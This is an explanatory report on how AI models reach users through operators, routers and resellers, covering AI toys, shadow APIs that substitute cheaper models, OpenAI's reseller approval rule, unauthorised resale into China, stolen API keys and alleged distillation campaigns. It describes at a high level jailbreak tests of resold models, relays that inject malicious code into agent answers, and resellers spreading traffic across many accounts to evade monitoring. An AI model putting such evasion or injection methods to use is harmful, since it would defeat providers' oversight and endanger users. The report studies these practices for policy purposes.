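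The toys PIRG tested also differ in too many ways to tell why Curio's rocket behaved better. Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data, but doesn't say which model powers the rocket. The difference could come from another model, a stricter system prompt or a filter.

An older test by Proof News shows why the model's version matters. In 2024, a reporter asked Claude about a bribe. The API version replied that it couldn't make an ethical judgement, while the chatbot's answer was firmly against bribes. Anthropic updated the API while the reporter was working on the story, and the newer version advised against taking the bribe. One question can't establish a pattern, but a tester who missed the update would have attributed the difference to the app when it was partly due to the model's version.

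### Should developers leave safety to operators?

The case for relying on operators is that they know their users. A toymaker knows that children will use its product, and the contract-checking firm knows which companies pay for its app. Curio's rocket suggests that a small company can build reasonably strict limits around a general-purpose model. Curio told Education Week (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026) that its products centre on parental permission and control and that it had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety.

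But knowing the users doesn't give an operator a reason to spend money protecting them. Parents comparing two toys in a shop can't see the system prompt or the filters. In 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals, led by the children's advocacy group Fairplay and PIRG, signed a letter complaining that toymakers don't disclose enough about their models, testing and safeguards. A company that spends more on safety may therefore gain few customers from it.

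FoloToy seems to have lacked the motive to make its bear safer more than the ability. It was selling a safer version within about a month of PIRG's report, although its new supplier may have helped, and it could presumably have made the bear safer before first selling it. Smaller operators may find this harder, especially if none of their staff understand how a model's safeguards weaken over an hour of conversation.

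Developers could also easily ask operators what they are building, but some don't. In March 2026, PIRG reported that it had signed up for API access with several developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use its models and whether the product was for minors.

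Asking didn't stop PIRG. It built simulated teddy bears on Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, and needed less than 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Anthropic allows products for minors if they follow its extra guidelines, so the bear wasn't necessarily against its rules. Asking is still useful because it helps Anthropic know which customers to watch. In an interview excerpted by Briefly, R.J. Cross of PIRG said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children.

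Operators are better placed to choose the settings, but the evidence from the toys gives little support for letting them judge their own work. Developers could require makers of children's products to identify themselves, then test a sample of those products, without going back to reviewing every app. The four toys in PIRG's 2025 test together cost $494 at list price. PIRG later found more than two dozen toys advertised as using leading AI models, and a developer could check whether their makers were among its customers.

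## What do developers lose sight of when an intermediary resells access?

Checking toymakers' names against a developer's customer list works only if the toymakers buy directly from the developer. A toymaker that gets its model through a router won't be on the list, because the router holds the account. The router may be the only company that knows who its customers are. It can also change the request, the answer or even the model.

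### One key for many customers

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* explains that Google, Anthropic and Meta each designed their API differently, so programmers have to rewrite code when they switch models. A router accepts requests in one format and translates them into each developer's format.

Suppose the software firm moves its contract-checking app from Bedrock to a router. The app sends the prompt to the router with a key the router issued. The router checks the firm's balance and picks a model, perhaps the cheapest available. It then replaces the firm's key with its own, forwards the prompt and passes the answer back. If the first supplier doesn't respond, the router may try another. The model's developer sees the router's key on every request, so it can't tell from the key which of the router's customers sent it.

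AI gateways do similar work, but companies often use them to control their own staff's access. In November 2026, Microsoft made its Azure AI Gateway generally available as a separate service for governing access to models and tools from several providers, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026). If a company's gateway uses the company's own OpenAI key, OpenAI sees the same account as it would without the gateway. The developer loses sight of the customer only when the intermediary uses its own key instead.

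### What OpenRouter knows about its customers

OpenRouter, a New York company, offers more than 300 models at their developers' prices and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to the Chinese commentary *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (Huxiu, 2026). In August 2026, the payments company Stripe announced that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), prompt and chat logging is off by default, though OpenRouter may still collect network addresses and records of which models a customer used and how much. A customer who turns logging on gives OpenRouter a permanent licence to use the text for its own business, which includes selling it in anonymised form. An administrator who turns logging on only to debug an app might not expect to grant such a licence.

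OpenRouter also uses a model to sort prompts into categories, so that it can publish rankings of what people use AI for. The agreement allows this only for usage statistics, not for monitoring. Unless the customer has turned on logging, OpenRouter discards the prompt afterwards and doesn't link the category to an account, so the system couldn't identify a customer who kept asking about malware.

OpenRouter's customers must accept the terms of each model's supplier and are solely responsible for any breach. If OpenRouter detects a breach or hears of one from the supplier, either company can suspend the customer's access to that model. The customer then has to settle the matter with the supplier, which could be awkward if the supplier knows the customer only as part of OpenRouter's traffic.

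The agreement says each supplier, including OpenAI, "retains sole control over access to its AI Model". But without end-user identifiers or OpenRouter's help, OpenAI could block one user only by cutting off OpenRouter entirely. Customers can avoid this problem by giving OpenRouter their own API keys, because the model's developer then sees a separate account for each customer.

Cutting off a company for misuse may also not stop its staff from using OpenRouter. One clause lets an enterprise customer's staff keep using the service as individuals, under OpenRouter's general terms, after the enterprise agreement ends. The clause makes no exception for companies cut off for misuse, although the general terms might let OpenRouter refuse their staff.

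Privacy depends on where the router sends each request. Some suppliers store prompts or use them for training. OpenRouter doesn't opt customers out, so an administrator has to exclude those suppliers or select zero data retention. If the software firm forgot, a supplier that the freight company had never heard of could train a model on the freight company's contract.

A router can also spread one person's misuse among several developers. If it divides the requests among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each company may receive too few to trigger an alert, as in the earlier calculation. Only the router receives them all, so its operator is best placed to look for a pattern, but the operator can do little if it stores neither prompts nor records of flags.

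Some intermediaries alter the answers, which is especially dangerous with AI agents because they may run commands in the answer. According to Huxiu, the paper *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid relay services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy AWS credentials and one stole cryptocurrency. Most did none of these things. The developer is unlikely to notice such an attack, since its classifiers scored the harmless answer that left its servers.

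### Do resellers deliver the model they advertise?

Researchers first examined model substitution among companies that host open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can run the published weights and compare the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues audited such services and considered whether secure hardware could prove which model was running. For closed models such as GPT-5, an outside researcher has to compare answers with those from the developer's own API.

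Zhang and colleagues did this for "shadow APIs", which they define as services that use their own accounts to sell access to closed models in places the developers don't serve, without documenting where the access comes from. They excluded OpenRouter because it discloses its routing, and they also excluded cloud platforms such as Azure OpenAI. Their results therefore don't show whether OpenRouter delivers the models it lists.

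The researchers began with the code published with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services. Eleven were built on free software that pools access to many models, mostly a program called OneAPI and its successor. Four have since closed.

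Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 combinations of service and model. The researchers sent the same questions, with the same settings, to the services and the official APIs, and ran each test three times.

The largest gap appeared on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through the official API but about 37% through the shadow APIs, a difference of up to 47 percentage points. On a legal reasoning test, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs. Other results were much closer, with one of the three services averaging only 2.6 points below the official APIs on mathematics and science questions.

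The researchers used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to identify the models. It sends a model a set of questions chosen to reveal its typical responses, then finds the closest match in a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, so fake models don't appear to have caused the worst results, although Huxiu could give that impression by citing the 47-point gap and the 46% failure rate together. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The three services scored within a point of one another, so another possibility is that they all depended on the same supplier or the same faulty software. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

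The 11 mismatches also varied.

| Model advertised | Closest match | Number of services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A specific version of DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
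| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |

The six cases in the first four rows are consistent with sellers substituting cheaper models. In four others, the customer apparently received a larger or newer model, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, or the sellers may have used whatever access they had. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have supplied the newer model and still made a profit.

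In the two GPT-5 cases, the services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics contest. That is a difference of roughly two questions at most, and it seems unlikely that GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, would come so close. But a second method, Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source, also found that the services' answers differed from GPT-5's. So the services were probably supplying something other than the official GPT-5 in its normal settings, but not necessarily GLM-4-9B.

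Random error can't explain most of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six test services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false positive on average. But the trial included only three kinds of substitution, and it didn't test whether LLMmap confuses GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.

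The researchers also tried four ways of tricking the models into answering harmful requests and found no general pattern of resellers weakening refusals. With one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. The shadow APIs' score may be lower because a weaker or misconfigured model gives less useful answers to harmful requests, as it does to medical questions. With another trick, GPT-5-mini's score doubled at one service, but only from 0.02 to 0.04.

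Substitution mainly makes it harder for developers to learn how their models behave in other companies' products. If a toymaker buys what it believes is GPT-5 from a shadow API and the toy says something terrible, OpenAI may receive a complaint about a model it didn't supply. OpenAI couldn't suspend the toymaker's account either, because the toymaker doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer a simple way to check a model's identity. A dishonest seller might still recognise the check and use the real model to answer it, so customers would have to test the service repeatedly during ordinary use.

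### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI announced its new rule for intermediaries on 21 October 2026 in a post titled *Broad access through consistent standards*. Since 20 November, any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" has needed OpenAI's prior approval.

OpenAI says the rule is meant to keep safeguards consistent across the services through which people reach its models, EconoTimes reports. The refusals trained into a model remain when access is resold, but monitoring and investigation depend on what each intermediary does.

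Approved intermediaries must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected misuse, address OpenAI's concerns and align enforcement across their services. Huxiu takes the last requirement to mean that a user banned by one intermediary must be banned by the others. That goes further than EconoTimes' description, which could mean only that each intermediary must apply the rules consistently to its own products. A shared ban list would be technically possible if the services hashed email addresses in the same way, but a banned user could get around it with a new address.

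The exemption for ordinary apps has no clear boundary. The contract-checking app is exempt because OpenAI's model would power only one of its features. If the software firm started selling API keys that let customers send any prompt to GPT, it would need approval. A chat app that lets users choose among ten models is harder to classify, since users talk to each model almost directly.

Huxiu argues that an intermediary needs approval even if it buys through Bedrock or Azure. The policy's wording supports that reading, but OpenAI doesn't see Azure customers' prompts and would probably need Microsoft's help to find an unapproved reseller there.

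Huxiu expects the rule to cause particular trouble for b.ai, a service that Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, launched in May. By early July, b.ai had more than two million users, who can log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change drastically or give up GPT, because anonymity and accountability conflict. That conclusion seems too strong, since OpenAI's identifiers don't require names. b.ai could turn each user's blockchain address into a stable code and block the code after misuse. But a blocked user can create a new address in seconds, so b.ai would need another way to keep them out.

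OpenRouter may find it easier to win approval, as Huxiu predicts, but its June terms would make investigations hard. If OpenAI reported suspicious activity from the previous week, OpenRouter would by default have usage records and network addresses but not the prompts. It could store flagged exchanges or send identifiers for every customer, though some customers may have chosen OpenRouter because it keeps so little data.

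OpenAI's policy doesn't list approved services, so customers can't use it to check whether a reseller is authorised. A public list would help them avoid some of the sellers that Zhang and colleagues describe, although approval wouldn't guarantee that a service always delivered the advertised model.

### Keeping outputs away from rival models

The same policy revision tightened OpenAI's restrictions on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI argues that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published the day the new policy took effect, describes defences including the detection of coordinated campaigns.

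Intermediaries handle large volumes of answers. A company collecting training data through a router could hide its requests among those of thousands of other customers, and the router could also supply the data itself. OpenAI forbids passing on its models' answers to train a substitute, even if the company passing them on doesn't train anything. OpenRouter's licence to sell logged text therefore conflicts with OpenAI's policy if the text includes GPT's answers and the buyer is training a rival, unless OpenAI has agreed otherwise.

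Anthropic's recent change concerns the customer's location and ownership more than the intermediary's safeguards. Since 12 November, its policy has expressly barred organisations that are based in unsupported regions, or are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification. To apply the rule properly, an intermediary would need to know who owns its corporate customers, and a work email and a payment card may not reveal that. Anthropic's usage policy also refers to "authorized resellers", so Anthropic too distinguishes approved sellers from others.

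A commercial partnership with a cloud company is a different kind of approval. Fu Sheng, chairman of Cheetah Mobile, has promoted the company's EasyRouter service by citing its certified partnerships with Google Cloud and AWS, which Fu says bring discounts. Such a certificate may show that an intermediary has a legitimate source of access, but not that it meets OpenAI's standard for investigating misuse.

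### Could approval be used against competitors?

Routers let a customer replace GPT with Claude or Gemini by changing one setting, without opening a new account or rewriting an app. Fu expects models to become interchangeable and most of the profit to go to the companies that connect customers to them. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to prevent that. Under the approval rule, it could refuse or delay approval, or attach conditions that a small router couldn't afford to meet.

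Huxiu suggests that requiring approval could benefit large routers that comply by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. It also suspects that OpenAI wants to stop sellers who offer access at 5% to 30% of the official price from cutting into its revenue. That explains the new rule less well, because OpenAI already prohibited the sale of API keys, and many of those sellers rely on stolen or shared accounts and are unlikely to apply for approval. The rule mostly burdens companies like OpenRouter, which already charges the official price and adds a fee.

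The safety concern is real because a user OpenAI has banned can return through a router, hidden among the router's other customers. Requiring routers to send identifiers and investigate misuse would make this harder.

OpenAI also has reasons not to put too much pressure on routers. Huxiu points out that routers reach customers who don't buy directly and who can very easily switch to other models. If OpenAI refused to serve a large router, some of its users would probably move to Claude or Gemini instead of opening an OpenAI account. OpenAI is also promoting a shared format for API requests, which Vercel and others have adopted. The Decoder notes that this would favour OpenAI because competitors would have to adapt to its approach. But a common format would also make it easier for developers to leave OpenAI without using a router.

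Still, the policy gives OpenAI more discretion than the safety reason requires. It has no detailed standard for approval, no deadline for a decision and no commitment to explain a refusal. Customers can appeal against enforcement decisions, but the policy doesn't specify whether rejected applicants can. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promised consistent, proportionate enforcement based on documented conduct and risk, but didn't explain how this would work.

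The duty to align enforcement could also affect OpenAI's competitors directly. If a router had to close a user's whole account after a breach of OpenAI's policy, the user would lose access to Claude and Gemini too. Blocking only that user's access to GPT would protect OpenAI's models without giving OpenAI influence over access to other companies' models. A published standard could specify which response is required and let rejected routers show that they had met it. If OpenAI then rejected a router that sent identifiers, investigated reports and blocked misusers, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

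## How large is the unauthorised trade in access?

Many resellers never seek the approval that OpenAI requires. Some sell access to American models to customers in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use of their models. Others sell accounts stolen from companies that pay for them. The two trades overlap because some of the resellers serving China get their access from stolen accounts. Resale in China mainly reduces a developer's control over who uses its model, while account theft leaves the company that owns the account billed for other people's use.

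### Selling American models in China

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to American models, according to a single occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that such sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

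The Korean columnist 안's *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026) says The Information put the number of sellers in China between thousands and tens of thousands. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats only the higher figure. Such a wide range is closer to a guess than a count, and both accounts draw on the same reporting.

Researchers can count servers more reliably than they can count sellers. The security company Team Cymru looked for relays, servers that pass customers' prompts to a model under the relay's own accounts. It confirmed 10,867 in an eight-day scan and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The increase may partly reflect more scanning. The number of relays also differs from the number of sellers, because one seller can run many relays and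 a group of friends can run one for themselves.

Team Cymru examined 304 relays at American hosting companies more closely. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. If the other relays were used as heavily, 80,000 of them would serve about a million addresses. This is a rough upper guess, since one customer may use several relays and these 304 may be busier than most.

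Unauthorised access sells at steep discounts. 안 reports that in May, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found Claude on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found even larger discounts a month later. The cheapest of 49 relays had a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest had one of 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, so the buyer pays about 0.13 yuan, or roughly two American cents, for each dollar of usage. Lenhard mistakenly describes this as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent.

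A seller who paid Anthropic's full price and charged two cents per dollar of usage would lose about 98 cents on each dollar, so the seller must be paying less or earning money another way. Some sellers use stolen or promotional credit, some substitute cheaper models, and some sell their customers' conversations. The low prices also make it hard to estimate what developers lose, because a student who pays two cents might never have paid a dollar and might be getting a model other than Claude.

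Many buyers are academics and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to IANS. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more unusual customers. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to study orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. In another case, a Chinese app studio relied on access from resellers to run dating apps in which more than 4,700 AI characters posed as people. The characters talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks.

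Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Serious misuse may therefore be a small share of the trade, though misuse is harder to find among a reseller's other customers.

Anthropic bans accounts that it links to resellers, and can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from a barred country. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected developers. But Qian found that no single business runs the whole supply chain. 안 explains that if a developer shuts down one part, the remaining suppliers and customers have a reason to replace it quickly.

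### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could often use Claude without a reseller, through a subsidiary in a country that Anthropic served. Anthropic then barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The rule also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud platform. Anthropic argued that governments in those regions can compel such firms to share data or help intelligence agencies.

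An Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and some of that business to go to competitors. The Decoder describes Anthropic as the first major American AI company to adopt such a rule. The rule is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up paying customers for security reasons, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

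The November 2026 revision makes clear that the rule also covers control without majority ownership. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the software firm with the contract-checking app. The group's share of the firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. The 2025 wording left room to argue about such a case. The word "controlled" probably covers it, so the firm would lose access to Claude.

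Anthropic's current policy also forbids customers to resell Claude through unauthorised means or to give anyone, including their own end users, access that breaches its regional rules. The software firm could therefore break the policy by selling subscriptions to a company in Shanghai, even if the firm were entirely British.

The rule is hard to apply on a cloud platform. AWS holds the customer's registration details on Amazon Bedrock, so it is more likely than Anthropic to find out who owns the customer. But those details may name only the Singapore company. IANS reports that some resellers have set up companies abroad to sign contracts with Anthropic or AWS. The Atlantic Council warns that ownership is hard to trace when investment crosses borders, and that rules based on named companies and countries lag behind the market. It therefore recommends policies that cover the whole network of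 subsidiaries and resellers.

Anthropic's rule does avoid relying on a list of company names, but a company can change hands after it signs up.

### Stolen accounts

The theft of AI accounts is called "LLMjacking", after the abbreviation for large language models. A thief uses a company's cloud or model account, or sells access to it, and the company gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on work by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that this has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills, and that credentials for language models are in demand on underground markets.

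Lenhard heard second-hand stories of companies losing millions of dollars a day to abuse of their AI services, and counts repeated claims of free credit as abuse. So Google's figure is better evidence of what one theft can cost.

Some sellers advertise openly. One popular relay program's web page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access through relays and two that sell AI accounts, according to Markovic. Team Cymru says the account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also steal credentials, so a buyer can't assume that a cheap account is stolen or that it is legitimate.

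A stolen key may do its owner more harm than the bill. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's records would have shown the attacks under the name of the company whose key was stolen.

In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused ten unidentified people of using keys stolen from Azure OpenAI customers and selling access, along with tools for producing material that Microsoft's safeguards were meant to block. Microsoft said it had discovered the misuse in July 2024. A federal court in Virginia allowed it to seize a website the group depended on.

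In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members of the group, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the group's customers had made fake sexual images of celebrities and others, and that it was preparing to refer the case to US and foreign law enforcement. The lawsuit disrupted the business and exposed some of the people behind it, but lawsuits are slow and only a large company can easily afford one. The people in the images were also victims, and they had no account where they could have noticed the misuse.

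### Training rival models on resold answers

American developers say some of the largest users of resold access are competitors collecting answers to train their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this. It attributed 13 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the companies got access through proxy services that resell Western models.

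In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
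| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The report also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of secretly owning a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It gives no number of exchanges for either company.

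Alibaba's total would have had to grow by about two million exchanges a day throughout June and July to go from 29 million to 151 million by the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic puts Alibaba's peak at nearly three million a day, but part of the increase is probably earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba after writing to the senators.

These totals don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the results. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users.

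If so, those customers were victims too. One appeared to be linked to the Chinese military and uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, thinking Kimi would analyse it. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database through DeepSeek. Xiaomi's traffic included the names and contact details of people who had used its models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

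On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). An earlier disclosure, quoted by Just Security, described DeepSeek employees collecting answers from American models and getting around OpenAI's restrictions through third-party routers.

The American government supports the developers' account. The White House made similar accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies say the Chinese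 government was "likely" aware, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence for this.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from one another's models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The accused companies have said less. CyberScoop couldn't immediately reach the three named in February, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) went to press in June. That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

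Outsiders can verify only part of what Anthropic says. Anthropic has the logs, and its claims are specific enough for the companies to dispute, but it also wants stricter export controls, and nobody outside can check how it linked an account to a company. Team Cymru independently confirmed that the relays exist and are busy, but not who used the answers or why. It saw 17 relays upload about 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they downloaded. This could be a sign of automated collection or of ordinary coding tools, which also upload large files and get short answers.

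The claim about Fable is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable for its Kimi K3 model, according to War on the Rocks. The September advisory makes the same connection. On 23 July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that the evidence was lacking. By then, Fable 5 had been available for only three days in June and about three weeks in July. That was enough time to refine a model with Fable's answers, but very little time to build one from them. According to Anthropic's own report, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models.

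The Chinese government had publicly rejected the American accusations, but its internet regulator took at least part of Anthropic's report seriously. The regulator questioned all seven companies named in the report and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to 안's summary of reporting by The Information. 안 discloses working as a sales partner for MiniMax in South Korea. The regulator had not decided on any penalty, and an investigation doesn't establish guilt. 안 suggests that the regulator was concerned about Chinese police and military data reaching an American company.

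### Who could have noticed first?

The victim of a stolen key often gets the clearest warning. Suppose the software firm normally spends $20,000 a year on Claude, or about $55 a day, and a thief runs up $300,000 in charges in three weeks. That is more than $14,000 a day, about 260 times the usual amount. The firm could see the increase on its billing page, and so could the cloud company, without reading any prompts. A spending limit would cap the loss, but it could also shut down the app if it suddenly became popular. A thief who spent only another $55 a day would be much harder to notice.

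Terms like OpenAI's make the customer responsible for everything done through its account. Under such terms, the software firm would owe the $300,000 unless its supplier forgave the debt. A supplier that expects to be paid has less reason to look for unusual spending. If it waived fraudulent charges above a fixed amount, it would have more reason to look, and small customers would be protected.

Resellers can spread their traffic thinly across many accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, so no single account would have stood out for volume. Alibaba's traffic was far more conspicuous, averaging about 850 exchanges per account at its peak. In either case, the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together, which may depend more on sign-up and payment records than on the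 prompts. Anthropic says it uses such records to trace groups of accounts to an organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves less. When it banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts together, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

Payment companies can see money going to a reseller whichever model it sells, while developers can't. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after new American models came out, but cautions that its data can't confirm the cause. The pattern may help identify resellers, but WeChat and Alipay have little reason to enforce an American company's rules.

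| Case | Who had the best chance of noticing first | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Resale in China | The developer, or a payment company that recognised the seller | The developer, and buyers who received a cheaper model |
| A barred owner using a cloud platform | The cloud company | The developer, which loses control if the owner stays hidden and revenue if it enforces the rule |
| A stolen key | The victim or its cloud company | The victim, unless the supplier waives the bill |
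| The Azure OpenAI accounts | Microsoft or the account holders | The account holders, Microsoft and the people in the images |
| Training on resold answers | The developer, or the reseller that kept the conversations | The developer, and users whose conversations were sold or forwarded |

Anthropic's September figures may miss copying through Bedrock, because Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts sent there. For Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says Zhipu copied, AWS has no stored Bedrock text to check either.

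The September advisory asks developers, cloud platforms and routers to share what they know about suspected copying, but SecureWorld notes that it doesn't say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. The advisory also recommends that developers give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. That could waste a copier's money, but a legitimate business that sends millions of requests might receive the same treatment. If that business bought its access through a cloud platform, it might not know which company to ask about it.

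## Can access be limited to vetted users when others deliver the model?

Bans come after the misuse, so for some models Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers before granting access. They do this mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. For example, a security team may need an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw it found is real, and a thief would want the same code. Checking who is asking might distinguish the two when a classifier that sees only the request can't.

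### From invitations to applications

Anthropic began by inviting about 50 organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, in April 2026. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix important software before attackers had similar tools. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

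Cloud customers could use the model only if they were chosen for access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an initial list of permitted organisations, which AWS's account teams contacted directly. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a private preview for a select group of Google Cloud customers.

Since October, organisations and some individuals have been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include the current Mythos model. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

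| Tier | Who can apply | What the developer asks for | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, a description of the work and, for organisations, registration details | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional testing and a statement that staff have had background checks | Authorised attacks on computer systems, and writing exploits |
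| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
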